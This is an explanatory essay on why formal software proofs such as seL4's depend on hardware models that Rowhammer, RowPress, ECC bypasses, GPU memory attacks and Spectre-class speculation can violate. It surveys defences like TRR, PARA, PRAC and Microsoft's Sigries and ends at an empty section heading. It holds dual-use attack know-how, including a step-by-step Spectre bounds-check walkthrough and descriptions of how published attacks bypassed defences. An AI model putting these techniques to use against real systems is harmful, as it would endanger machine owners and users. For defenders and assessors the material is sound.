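# Hardware and physical attacks that software verification cannot close

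## What a software proof assumes about the machine beneath it

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program or circuit design meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which catches only the bugs triggered by the inputs tried, a proof covers every input. But a proof can only be about mathematical objects, so it also needs a hardware model, which is a mathematical description of the machine that will run the program. If the physical machine departs from this model because of a design bug, a worn part or an attack, the proof no longer guarantees what the program will do.

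For a long time this mattered to few people, because few programs had such proofs. That is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program, from launch to exit, on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. As such proofs become easier to produce, hardware accounts for a larger share of the residual risk, meaning the chance of a breach that remains once the software is provably correct.

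### What the seL4 proofs establish

The most thoroughly verified system software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and keeps programs out of each other's memory. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The first correctness proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script.

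That proof established functional correctness, meaning that the specification permits everything the C code does. For some processors, a second proof extends the result to the binary code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation), availability (it cannot block other programs' access to their resources) and confidentiality (it cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation). These are strong statements, but Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

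Not every processor has the full set of seL4 proofs. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness for 64-bit x86. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, finished confidentiality for 64-bit Arm in August 2026. All of the proofs apply only to a single processor core. To judge the assurance of a system that runs on seL4, one therefore has to know its chip and configuration.

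The best evidence of where defects remain after a proof comes from the seL4 project, which reports no functional-correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every category the proofs leave out: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. This is the project's own count, but the pattern is what one would expect if the proofs work.

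### The published assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to hold for the theorems to apply. Two items concern software that the proofs skip. About 340 lines of Arm assembly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and talk directly to the hardware, and the proof takes them as correct. It also starts from a kernel that something has already loaded and initialised properly, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code.

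A software proof's most important assumption is that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. A processor bug violates this assumption, as does a voltage dip that an attacker times to coincide with a password check, or an extra circuit added at the factory. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware is buggy or somebody can make it misbehave.

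The seL4 proof also makes an assumption about hardware management. Its model leaves out the processor's caches and translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The proof assumes that the assembly code manages both correctly and that, when it does, they have no effect on what the kernel computes. Caches are small memories close to the core that hold copies of recently used data and can be read much faster than main memory. The TLB serves a similar purpose for addresses. Programs use virtual addresses, and the hardware looks up the matching physical locations in page tables. *Side-Channel Security* (Gruss and Czerny, 2025) explains that the TLB stores recent translations because a fresh lookup means a trip to main memory.

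The proofs fully cover how the kernel uses virtual memory to separate programs from each other. But virtual memory's address translation also affects how the kernel reaches its own memory. For this access, the developers worked out by hand which conditions would keep memory behaving normally, then proved that the kernel meets them. If they had missed a condition, the proof checker would not have detected the omission.

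Disks, network cards and graphics processors can use direct memory access (DMA) to write to main memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proof assumes that the machine has no such devices or that none of them misbehaves. Many processors have a unit, the IOMMU, that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of seL4's verified configurations takes it into account. The theorem carries over to a machine with DMA devices only if somebody verifies their drivers too.

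The last item on the list is side channels, the physical or timing effects of a computation from which an observer can learn secrets. They matter only to the confidentiality proof, which assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 project says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, where one program leaves information in some piece of state and another reads it, but not timing channels. Work on closing timing channels in the operating system, called time protection, was still in progress in June, when *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) described its obstacles.

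Individual theorems can add their own conditions. In 2018, seL4's information-flow proof held only if the system delivered no device interrupts to applications, which is a severe restriction for many products.

The software items on this list are not permanent. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, built with AI agents, about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof covers the boot code, all the assembly and the management of page tables. It applies to the finished binary, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted either. It still relies on the proof checker, a script that loads the binary into the checker, a check on the axioms, and a formal model of the RISC-V processor. The first three are small pieces of software that people can inspect, but the processor model is an assumption about every chip that will ever run the kernel.

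### The layers below the software

A software proof usually stops at the instruction set, the specification of what each instruction does to registers and memory. The microarchitecture beneath it consists of the caches, predictors and buffers that make a processor fast and that the instruction set does not describe. Engineers implement both in the chip's source code, written at register-transfer level (RTL). Software tools turn the RTL into a network of gates, small circuits that each compute a basic logical function, and then into a layout, the geometric pattern that a factory prints onto silicon. The chip goes into a package, which connects it to a board with memory, a power supply and other chips.

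Engineers treat each layer's specification as a contract that the layer above relies on. Andrew Myers of Cornell University, speaking at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019), said the flaw is that these contracts specify which results a layer may produce but not how long it takes to produce them. Secret data can therefore influence timing without any layer violating its contract. Timing was left out deliberately, so that chip designers would be free to make the next processor faster.

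The software proof also does not show that a layer satisfies even the contract it has. Formal specifications of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, and seL4's binary proof connects to them, but it does not show that a given processor obeys its specification. Proofs about the RTL can show part of this, but they concern a design. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that such an abstraction helps only insofar as it represents the manufactured and deployed chip.

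Several of the attacks on these layers depend on how caches and main memory work. A cache holds a limited number of fixed-size blocks, called lines, and evicts old ones to make room for new ones. Programs that share a cache therefore affect each other's speed, and a program can tell from the delay whether data was in the cache or had to come from main memory. Main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a microscopic capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Their charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. The model behind a software proof omits all of this and assumes that a memory location holds the last value written there.

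### The conditional theorem and its floor

Every theorem about software on a machine has the form *if the machine matches model M, the software satisfies specification S*. The machine matches M if M allows everything the machine does that is relevant to S. Leip lists some of the assumptions behind the x86 proof: the processor matches the specific one in the developers' test machine, the Linux kernel does not refuse certain requests for memory, and nothing from outside interferes with the running program, which is the assumption an attacker tries to break.

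Take a breach to be any violation of S on the real machine. Its probability splits into two parts:

P(breach) = P(breach, and the machine matches M) + P(breach, and the machine departs from M)

A sound proof makes the first term zero but does not change the second, which is the chance that M fails in a way that violates S. More proof effort against the same M cannot reduce the residual risk below this second term, whether the proof covers only the kernel or the whole software stack, from the kernel to the applications. Reducing the risk further requires improving the hardware, keeping attackers away from it, or proving the software correct against a richer model that includes more of what the hardware does. The second term is hard to estimate numerically.

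Whether a departure from M matters depends on the property being proved. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) discusses a proof that Arm's instruction set isolates programs from each other. The proof's model assigns one fixed value to certain results that Arm's manual calls "unknown", but the value may vary on real chips. The isolation proof probably still holds, because the manual also forbids those values from leaking protected information. But it could also be proved in the model that some instruction always returns the same unknown value, and that proof would be worthless.

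Some differences between the hardware and the model used in a proof are very small. In November 2012 a team that included Murray finished a 3.5-person-year proof that seL4 prevents unwanted information flows. They noted that the proof might miss flows through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the platform they had verified. The kernel did not clear a marker that the processor keeps for exclusive access to memory, and one program could conceivably use it to signal to another that was supposed to be isolated from it. Arm had documented the marker, but the model omitted it because the kernel did not use it. The team responded by stating and proving confidentiality over a fuller model of the instruction set, to find out whether there were other such channels.

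The information-flow proof for seL4 covered only storage channels. Spectre, a 2018 attack on processors that run instructions ahead of time on a guess, leaks through timing. Böhme (2024) therefore goes too far in writing, in *Guarantees in Software Security*, that Spectre violates the property the proof established. Murray and van Oorschot give a better account. They treat a proof as a deduction about a model, which no observation of a real machine can refute. The attack instead refutes the empirical claim that "this system is secure." The gap between model and machine is still serious, but an evaluator can concentrate on the proof's assumptions because the proof takes thousands of lines of C out of consideration.

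### A hypervisor proved correct on a machine without caches

Timing leaks fall outside the theorem's scope, so the theorem remains true. A worse problem arises when hardware makes the proved property false on the real machine. A clear example involves a hypervisor, a program that runs whole operating systems as its guests and keeps them apart. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) describes one for ARMv7 processors whose developers proved its memory isolation with a theorem prover and a detailed processor model. For speed, the hypervisor let each guest prepare its own page tables and checked them before use, but the processor model did not include caches.

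Arm processors allow two virtual addresses to refer to the same physical location, one going through the cache and the other straight to memory. A hostile guest could use such a pair to leave one value in the cache and a different one in memory. The hypervisor would then check the harmless value from the cache. Later the cache would evict its copy without writing it back, because the copy was not marked as modified. The next read would come from memory and return the unchecked value.

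This cannot happen on a machine without caches, where a location has only one value at a time. The proof was valid for that machine, but on a real one the researchers subverted the hypervisor's integrity. They used the same technique to recover a 128-bit encryption key from a protected service on a Raspberry Pi 2. The attacks required only control of software on the machine, not physical access.

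In *Formal Verification of Integrity-Preserving Countermeasures Against Cache Storage Side-Channels*, Nemati, Baumann and colleagues repaired the proof by adding caches to the model. They showed that the hypervisor can restore data integrity either by accepting input only from a region of memory that is always cacheable or by flushing any location the guest has touched from the cache before reading it. Existing tools can check many of the remaining conditions on the simpler cacheless model, which makes the repair practical. The extended model still has only one core and one level of cache, and it omits timing. x86 processors with a feature called self-snooping appear to be immune to the problem, so the same source code, with the same proof, can be safe on one chip and exploitable on another.

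### Who can break the model

How much the floor matters to a given system depends on who can reach the hardware, and how.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Reach of one working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Code on the same machine | Run a program beside the victim's, as a cloud customer, an app or a script in a web page does | Every machine with the same flaw |
| Network only | Send messages and time the replies | Any machine online, but few hardware flaws respond to messages alone |
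| Within metres | Record electromagnetic or other emissions | One target at a time |
| Possession | Open the device, probe it, disturb its power supply | One device at a time, unless devices share a secret |
| Role in design or manufacture | Alter the circuit before the chip exists | Every chip made from the altered design |
| Access to shipments | Add or swap components in finished equipment | The consignments the attacker intercepts |

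Attacks by code running on the same machine scale best, because copying a program takes no effort. They also threaten a verified kernel's main purpose, which is to keep hostile programs apart. Ernie Brickell, who led security architecture reviews at Intel, told the National Academies workshop that a flaw low in the machine is more serious when software much higher up can exploit it. Hardware makers can fix some of these flaws with updates, but never all of them, because some component has to check the updates and cannot itself be patched. A change to a chip's design can reach just as many victims, but far fewer people are in a position to make one.

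Physical possession is the least scalable kind of access for stealing one device's data, but an attacker can also buy a single device, take it apart and find something that holds for all the others. Brickell gave the example of processor makers encrypting their hardware patches with a global key stored in many processors. A capable adversary might extract the key from one of them, probably without leaving any sign. Possession doesn't always involve theft either, since the company that runs a data centre has possession of the servers people rent there.

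## Rowhammer and memory that changes without being written

Rowhammer is a flaw in DRAM that breaks the hardware model's assumption that a memory location keeps the last value written to it. A program that accesses some rows of memory often enough can change bits in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no permission to access. The attacker only needs to run ordinary code on the same machine.

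### How reading one row changes another

Each DRAM cell consists of a capacitor and a transistor that acts as its switch. A wire called the wordline runs along each row of cells and controls their switches. When the memory controller (the part of the processor that sends commands to memory) activates a row, the wordline turns on the switches, and the charge flows out to circuits that sense and hold the values. The controller must close this row before it can activate another in the same bank, a block of rows that share one set of sensing circuits.

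Each time a DRAM row opens and closes, it slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Defects in the silicon near an open wordline capture electrons and release them when the wordline closes. Some of these electrons drift into a neighbouring cell, which can eventually turn a stored 1 into a 0. An open wordline can also pull electrons out of a neighbouring cell, and not all of them return, which can turn a 0 into a 1. In the dense layout of modern chips, a row adds electrons to half of its neighbour's cells and removes them from the other half.

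A single activation does not flip a bit, and each refresh restores the victim row's charge, so the attacker has to fit enough activations between two consecutive refreshes of that row. The minimum number that flips a bit is the Rowhammer threshold. Double-sided hammering, which activates the rows on both sides of the victim, lowers the number needed from each.

A related effect, RowPress, comes from keeping a row open for a long time instead of opening it often. It needs far fewer activations than Rowhammer and mostly flips different cells. Defences that count activations must therefore also limit how long the memory controller keeps a row open.

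The physics is not fully settled. Earlier device models predicted that double-sided hammering would suppress flips from 0 to 1, but real chips flip in both directions. New simulations in the same paper match the measurements, but designers of defences still take the threshold from tests on chips because they cannot derive it from theory.

### What a flipped bit does to a correct kernel

Suppose the kernel writes a correct entry in a program's page table, and activity in a neighbouring row then flips one bit of the physical page number in that entry. The program's address now leads to a page that the kernel never assigned to it. Attackers can arrange memory so that this page is likely to contain a page table. If it does, the program can edit its own permissions and reach all of memory.

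The kernel has executed every instruction correctly and has no obvious way of detecting the change in memory. Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, point out that the corruption leaves no reliable trace that software can see. Some proposed kernels leave unused rows around sensitive data, but this requires knowing which rows are physically adjacent, which the chip does not expose to software.

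### How many activations fit between two refreshes

DDR5, the current generation of standard main memory, refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds and requires at least 46 nanoseconds between two activations in the same bank. That would allow about 696,000 activations between refreshes of a row, but refreshing takes up part of the time, so Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, put the attacker's maximum at 620,000. The table compares this maximum with the thresholds they quote.

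| Measurement | Threshold | Total activations needed | How often that fits in one DDR5 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, one side | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4 times |
| 2020, both sides | 4,800 per side | 9,600 | 65 times |
| Recent DDR5, both sides | 5,000 to 12,000 per side | 10,000 to 24,000 | 26 to 62 times |

The 2014 figure is for hammering from one side, so the table somewhat exaggerates the decline. Even so, an attack that once needed 6.4 milliseconds of uninterrupted hammering now needs about half a millisecond on the weakest recent chips.

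Researchers disagree about whether the threshold is still falling. Taneja and Qureshi report no further drop since 2020, and say the industry does not expect values below a few thousand. *REFault* (2025), which measured two DDR5 devices with refresh turned off, found a minimum of 16,000 and no improvement over DDR4. Other researchers design for much lower thresholds. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates defences at 500 and 250. All of the measured values come from samples, so they give only an upper bound on the threshold of the weakest cell a manufacturer ships.

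Refreshing all of the memory more often cannot close a gap this large. A typical refresh command blocks the memory for 350 nanoseconds, and the controller sends one every 3.9 microseconds, so refreshing already takes 9% of the time. Shortening the refresh window 62-fold would take more time than is available. Practical defences therefore have to refresh selectively or repair the damage afterwards.

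### Error-correcting codes

Servers and some workstations use memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the controller detect and repair errors. The usual code can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect, but not correct, two. Three wrong bits can look the same to the controller as a different single-bit error, in which case it changes the block to another wrong value and reports the error as corrected.

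Engineers designed these error-correcting codes for random faults, where three errors in one small block are extremely rare, but an attacker can look for places where they are more likely. Cojocar and Leong's *Rowhammer* (2026), written for Intel, lists successful bypasses on DDR3 (ECCploit) and DDR4 (ECC.fail). DDR5 adds a second code inside each memory chip, but researchers have still produced visible bit flips. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* concludes that current codes cannot reliably detect such errors because they were not designed as a security measure.

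Intel's proprietary variant, cryptographic ECC, transforms the data with a secret key before storing it, so an attacker can no longer predict which combination of bit flips will pass the check. Encrypting memory without checking its integrity does not give the same protection, and Google does not consider it a valuable defense against Rowhammer.

### Target row refresh

Since DDR4, memory chips have included a defence called target row refresh (TRR). The chip monitors activations and refreshes the neighbours of frequently activated rows early, using some of the time set aside for ordinary refreshes. Counting every row's activations exactly would take a lot of storage, so the chip tracks only a few rows. Woo and colleagues put the number at 4 to 28 per bank, out of tens of thousands.

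TRRespass defeated TRR by hammering many rows at once, so that TRR's tracker lost the real aggressor rows. Blacksmith improved on this with irregular patterns that directed more activations at the aggressors and fewer at decoys. DDR5 chips then came with better versions of TRR, whose workings the manufacturers did not publish, and these resisted attacks for a while.

Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse-engineered these newer versions. They found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay in step with thousands of refreshes. The Phoenix attack does this by correcting its timing whenever it slips. It flipped bits on all 15 SK Hynix modules tested, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it gained full control of a machine in under two minutes. Tripling the refresh rate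 stopped the attack but reduced performance by 8.4%. That remedy is specific to this pattern, because the shorter refresh window still has room for well over 100,000 activations.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a machine is safe. Established attacks on DDR4 memory caused no bit flips on machines with Intel's Raptor Lake processors. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *ρHammer* that these attacks accessed memory too slowly. The researchers switched to prefetch instructions, which request data without making the processor wait for it, and got 2,291 flips per minute.

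*SoK* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025) classifies 48 published hardware defences by the guarantee they offer. An empirical guarantee means only that the defence withstood the access patterns somebody tried, and TRR as manufacturers have deployed it offers this kind of guarantee. For a stated threshold, a probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure under any access pattern, and a deterministic guarantee rules failure out.

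### Graphics memory, with and without error correction

Until 2025, nobody had shown Rowhammer on the memory of a separate graphics card. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction (ECC) off. A single flip in a stored weight reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by as much as 80%. NVIDIA responded in a July 2025 notice that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

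Later attacks targeted permissions instead of data. GPUBreach corrupted the GPU's page tables and then took over the whole computer, even though the IOMMU restricted which parts of main memory the card could reach. But it found only about 45 bit flips per gigabyte, few enough for error correction to handle.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that GPUHammer's low number of bit flips offered little safety. They measured thresholds between 12,300 and 15,800 activations on four NVIDIA workstation cards. GPUHammer had activated an aggressor row roughly 17,000 times per refresh window, barely above the threshold, because most of its accesses went to decoys. GPUThor reaches up to 110,000 activations in the same window. With 6.6 times the intensity, it produced 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000, and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the most vulnerable card.

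At that density, several flips sometimes land in the same protected block. With error correction on, hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the code detected but could not correct, about one per hour. Each made the card unusable until a reset, so an attacker could use these errors to deny service to everyone sharing the card. The hammering also caused one silent corruption, in which three flips were treated as a single corrected error.

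Silent corruption and detected errors both led to full control of the host computer. The attack using silent corruption worked with the IOMMU enabled. The one using detected errors required the IOMMU to be off, and it was possible because the card keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough to use a corrupted page table. Finding suitable bit flips took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

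The researchers could test only one card with error correction on, and the attack did not work on the newer GPUs they tried or on those with other types of memory. The attack still matters for a verified stack, because a GPU computes with data that the proof assumes to be intact, and it is also one of the DMA devices that the seL4 proofs assume behave correctly.

### Random neighbour refresh

A defence known as PARA keeps no record of past accesses at all. Whenever the controller activates a row, it refreshes the row's neighbours with a small probability p. An attacker who knows the algorithm perfectly gains nothing from clever patterns, provided that the random numbers stay unpredictable. The chance that one aggressor row gets through T activations without triggering a refresh is

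(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT)

Taneja and Qureshi set p to 20/T, aiming for at most one failure per bank in 10,000 years of continuous attack. For a threshold of 3,000 activations per side, p is 1/150. A single aggressor then escapes with probability e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. In a double-sided attack, both aggressors have to escape, which has probability e^(−40), or about 4 × 10^(−18). An efficient implementation uses 3.5% of memory bandwidth while an attacker hammers at full speed.

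A proof checker could verify this mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes a value for T. The next table keeps p at 1/150 and shows what happens if the chip's real threshold is lower than the 3,000 the defence was configured for. The last column divides the 10,000-year target by the increase in the probability that both aggressors escape.

| Real threshold per side | Chance that both aggressors escape | Approximate time to failure, per bank |
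|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4 × 10^(−18) | 10,000 years |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10^(−12) | 6 days |
| 1,500 | 2 × 10^(−9) | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^(−6) | 1 second |

An error of a factor of two in one laboratory measurement reduces ten millennia to minutes. No proof about the algorithm would reveal this error, because the algorithm is correct in every row of the table. A cautious designer can choose a larger p, but that uses more bandwidth.

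### A defence deployed in the cloud

Microsoft built Sigries, which combines counting and random refresh, into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor. Sigries divides each memory bank into sub-banks and gives each sub-bank a small table of counters. Normal programs never overflow these tables, so Sigries doesn't slow them down. When an access pattern overflows a sub-bank's table, that sub-bank switches to random refresh for several minutes.

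Microsoft's engineers knew that the switch to random mode created a weakness. A row can enter random mode with half or more of its permitted activations already used, which leaves the random refresh few chances to catch it. The engineers therefore made switches rare, so that any one sub-bank is exposed for at most an hour per year.

Taneja and Qureshi object that an attacker need not stay in one sub-bank. They estimate that the processor has 6,144 sub-banks and that an attacker who moves between them can keep at least one exposed 70% of the time. They calculate a 4.2% chance of failure in each exposed window, which gives a failure after about 34 windows of 32 milliseconds, or roughly one second. Random refresh alone would last 13 years with all 768 banks under continuous attack. They also found that switching back from random refresh to counting, which Microsoft had considered safe, is unsafe.

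These numbers are uncertain because Taneja and Qureshi did not attack a real server and had to infer the deployed design's settings, which Microsoft has not published. But the argument doesn't depend much on the exact settings, because the estimate would rise only to ten seconds if every switch lasted ten times as long. The memory chips in these servers still have their own TRR, so the servers are no less protected than the many with no defence in the processor.

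Formal verification is good at finding this kind of mistake. Each mode is sound if a row enters it with no accumulated activations, but combining the modes violates that condition. A machine-checked proof of the whole controller would have had to account for the handover between them. Taneja and Qureshi's design handles it by splitting a single budget of 3,000 activations between the two modes. A proof of that design would still rely on a measurement for the 3,000 figure.

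### Counting every row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) removes the guesswork about which rows are under attack. JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, added it to DDR5 as an option. The memory chip keeps a counter for each row and updates it at every activation. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip raises an alert. The controller must then pause normal traffic to give the chip time to refresh the neighbouring rows at risk.

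Updating a counter lengthens the time to close a row from 16 to 36 nanoseconds. In simulations, Woo and colleagues found an average slowdown of 2.2% at DDR5's lowest speed and 14% at 8,000 million transfers per second, and they cite an estimate that the counters enlarge the chip's core by about 9%. Google, which helped define the standard, says that current DDR5 systems do not support it.

Sources also disagree about how much PRAC guarantees. Woo and colleagues cite two designs that protect chips even at thresholds below 100, while Herrmann and colleagues cite work showing that PRAC remains vulnerable to advanced attacks. Both can be right, because the standard lets manufacturers choose the limit, and they do not disclose it. "Supports PRAC" on a data sheet therefore means only that the chip includes the mechanism. Its security depends on how the manufacturer implemented it and on the same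 measured threshold as before.

Counters also create a new timing leak. One alert can lead to four refresh commands, each of which stalls an entire memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. Any program that uses the channel can notice the delay. Since alerts depend on how often programs have activated particular rows, the delay reveals information about other programs' memory use. Woo and colleagues note that researchers have already used Rowhammer defences as timing channels and to deny service. Kim and colleagues add that attackers can use such delays to work out the internal state of the defence and adapt to it. A buyer may therefore reduce a risk to integrity but take on a risk to secrecy.

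### What to ask a memory supplier

An assessor cannot settle these matters by reading the kernel's proof, and often not by testing the finished machine either. Cojocar and Leong stress that outsiders find it hard to validate protections that sit entirely inside the memory chip. The useful questions are specific ones:

- What is the lowest threshold anyone has measured on this chip revision, from one side and from both, and how does it change when rows stay open for longer? How many chips were in the sample, and did an independent laboratory do the testing? Intel now works with outside laboratories that assess modules for Rowhammer resistance on its platforms.
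- Is the guarantee deterministic, probabilistic or empirical, and for what threshold? If it is probabilistic, what failure rate does it give for the whole machine, with an attacker who moves between banks?
- Does the module implement PRAC, does the processor's memory controller support it, and is it switched on? DDR5 defines an optional test mode for the counters, so the assessor should also ask whether the chip has it. A system cannot use PRAC together with directed refresh, the DDR5 command by which a controller asks the chip to refresh a particular row's neighbours.
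- Which rows are physically adjacent? Chips rearrange row addresses internally and replace defective rows with spares. A controller that works out the neighbours for itself may refresh the wrong ones unless the supplier provides an accurate map.
- What happens after an error? The machine should report corrected errors, because an attacker searching for useful flips tends to cause many of them, and it should stop using data at once when an error is uncorrectable.

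Reporting memory errors is useful even when prevention fails. Herrmann and colleagues built a prototype in which a machine sends a remote verifier a signed record of its memory errors and PRAC alerts, so that other systems can refuse to interact with that machine. The prototype distinguished hammering from normal use in 20,000 simulated access patterns. An attacker who later takes over the kernel can suppress new entries but cannot erase old ones.

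If a supplier will not state a threshold, the assessor has no basis for any of the calculations above. It is then safer to treat memory integrity as an untested assumption and to keep untrusted programs off machines where a single flipped bit would matter.

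## Spectre-class attacks on prediction and shared caches

Spectre-class attacks let an attacker learn data they have no permission to read, while the kernel and every other program behave exactly as their specifications require. Unlike Rowhammer, which corrupts data that a proof assumes to be stable, these attacks don't corrupt data. In both cases, the attacker usually needs only to run ordinary code on the victim's machine.

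### Timing a cache access

A read from the nearest cache takes about a nanosecond, and a read from main memory can take a hundred times as long, so a program can tell them apart by timing them. Flush+Reload requires the attacker and victim to share some memory, such as a common software library. The attacker removes one line of it from the cache, waits while the victim runs, and then times a read of that line. If the read is fast, the victim has used the line. Without shared memory, the attacker can fill part of the cache with their own data and later check which of that data the victim has displaced.

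Cache timing reveals which addresses a program used, but not what they contained. This is dangerous when the address depends on a secret, as in encryption code that uses parts of the key to look up table entries. Programmers can avoid writing such code, but the timing differences are widespread. According to *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025), 65.9% of the weaknesses in a benchmark first written for Intel chips exist in all three commercial RISC-V processors tested, and only 6.8% exist in none.

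### A bounds check, step by step

Speculative execution turns this leak of addresses into a leak of memory contents. When a branch depends on a value in main memory, the processor could run hundreds of instructions in the time the value takes to arrive. Rather than wait, it predicts the outcome from how the branch went before and continues on that guess. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results.

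Suppose a trusted program contains these lines, and an attacker can choose i:

```
if (i < length) {
    x = table[i];
    y = probe[64 * x];
}
```

The table has 16 one-byte entries. A secret byte with the value 83 lies in memory where entry 1,000 would be. Cache lines are 64 bytes long, so each possible value of x leads to a different line of the probe array.

1. The attacker calls the code repeatedly with values of i below 16, and the predictor learns that the check succeeds.
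2. The attacker gets length and the probe array out of the cache, so that the next check will be slow.
3. The attacker calls the code with i = 1,000. While length is on its way from main memory, the processor predicts that the check will succeed. It reads the secret, 83, and then loads line 83 of the probe array.
4. The value of length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards x and y, but line 83 stays in the cache.
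5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 lines. Only line 83 is fast, so the secret byte is 83.

The instruction set requires the program to skip both reads when the check fails, and registers and memory end up as if it had. A proof that this program never reads beyond its table is still valid after the attack. WikiChip's *CVE-2017-5715* similarly describes a related variant as making "otherwise correctly executing code" expose information.

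A proof over the instruction set can establish that the secret byte does not affect the registers or memory the attacker can read directly after the call. But a secret byte of 83 leaves different lines in the cache than a secret byte of 84, and the usual hardware model does not include the cache. Leakage contracts are an attempt to add it by formally stating what a processor may reveal through timing.

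In this example the attacker must find suitable code in the victim, but a web browser runs code that the attacker supplies. Hadad and Afek (2018) describe a malicious page whose script speculatively reads past the end of its own array. The script could reach all the memory of the browser process, which may include data from other sites.

### Why new silicon fixed Meltdown but not Spectre

Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown together in January 2018. In Meltdown, an ordinary program tries to read the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but affected Intel chips passed the data to the following instructions before the block took effect, and those instructions could leave a trace in the cache. *ret2spec* (2018) classes this as a bug in Intel's out-of-order engine, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready. Operating systems worked around it by keeping the kernel's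 memory out of the address space that programs use. Designers can fix it in new chips by withholding the data until the permission check has passed, since no correct program needs data that fails the check.

In the bounds-check attack, the victim program had permission to read the secret byte and only its own if-statement ruled the access out, so there was no such missing check. A processor cannot distinguish an if-statement that protects a secret from one that does not. It could stop predicting, but it would lose much of its speed, so chip makers have largely left this variant to software. Trujillo and Yan list the usual remedies in *TONTOU*: a fence instruction after the check that halts speculation, or a mask that forces the address into a safe range while the processor is speculating. With either remedy, someone has to find every place that needs it.

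### Repairs and bypasses since 2018

Spectre v2 attacks indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program computes while it runs. The processor predicts these destinations too. An attacker who can train that prediction can make the kernel jump speculatively to a disclosure gadget, a piece of the kernel's own code that reads a secret and leaves a trace of it in the cache. As in the bounds-check example, the processor soon abandons the wrong path, but the trace remains.

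Trujillo and Yan trace the defences against Spectre v2 and the attacks that followed. The table gives the main ones.

| Defence | How it works | Later bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Replaces indirect jumps with return instructions, after placing a safe prediction for the return | Retbleed (2022) |
| jmp2ret (AMD) | Sends every kernel return through one protected location | Inception (2023) |
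| Hardware separation (eIBRS on Intel, AutoIBRS on AMD) | Keeps predictions trained by programs away from the kernel | On Intel, Branch History Injection (2022) and Branch Privilege Injection (2025) |
| Predictor barrier (IBPB) | Erases indirect-branch predictions when switching between programs or virtual machines | Post-barrier Spectre (2024) |
| Clearing or isolating the branch history | Stops programs from influencing the record of recent branches that the kernel's predictions depend on | Training Solo (2025) |
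| saferet (AMD) | Installs a safe prediction immediately before each return | Interrupt injection (2026) |

Several of these bypasses exploited implementation mistakes. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that Intel's barrier left some return predictions in place because of faulty microcode, the updatable low-level code inside the processor. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found a race condition in which an attacker could use a delay in predictor updates to train kernel predictions from an ordinary program. A proof about the chip's design could in principle rule out errors like these.

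Other defences failed because their designers underestimated the attacker. After Branch History Injection, experts believed that an attacker would need eBPF, which lets users run their own code inside the Linux kernel, and Linux had closed eBPF to ordinary users. In 2024 the VUSec group at VU Amsterdam used code already in the kernel instead. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Resurrect Spectre v2 Attack Against Intel CPUs* reported that the attack worked on what were then Intel's latest processors. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD, say existing defences are often ad hoc and too specific to the attack that prompted them. They propose limiting which secrets speculative code can reach, whatever path it takes.

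### Training Solo and the limits of isolation

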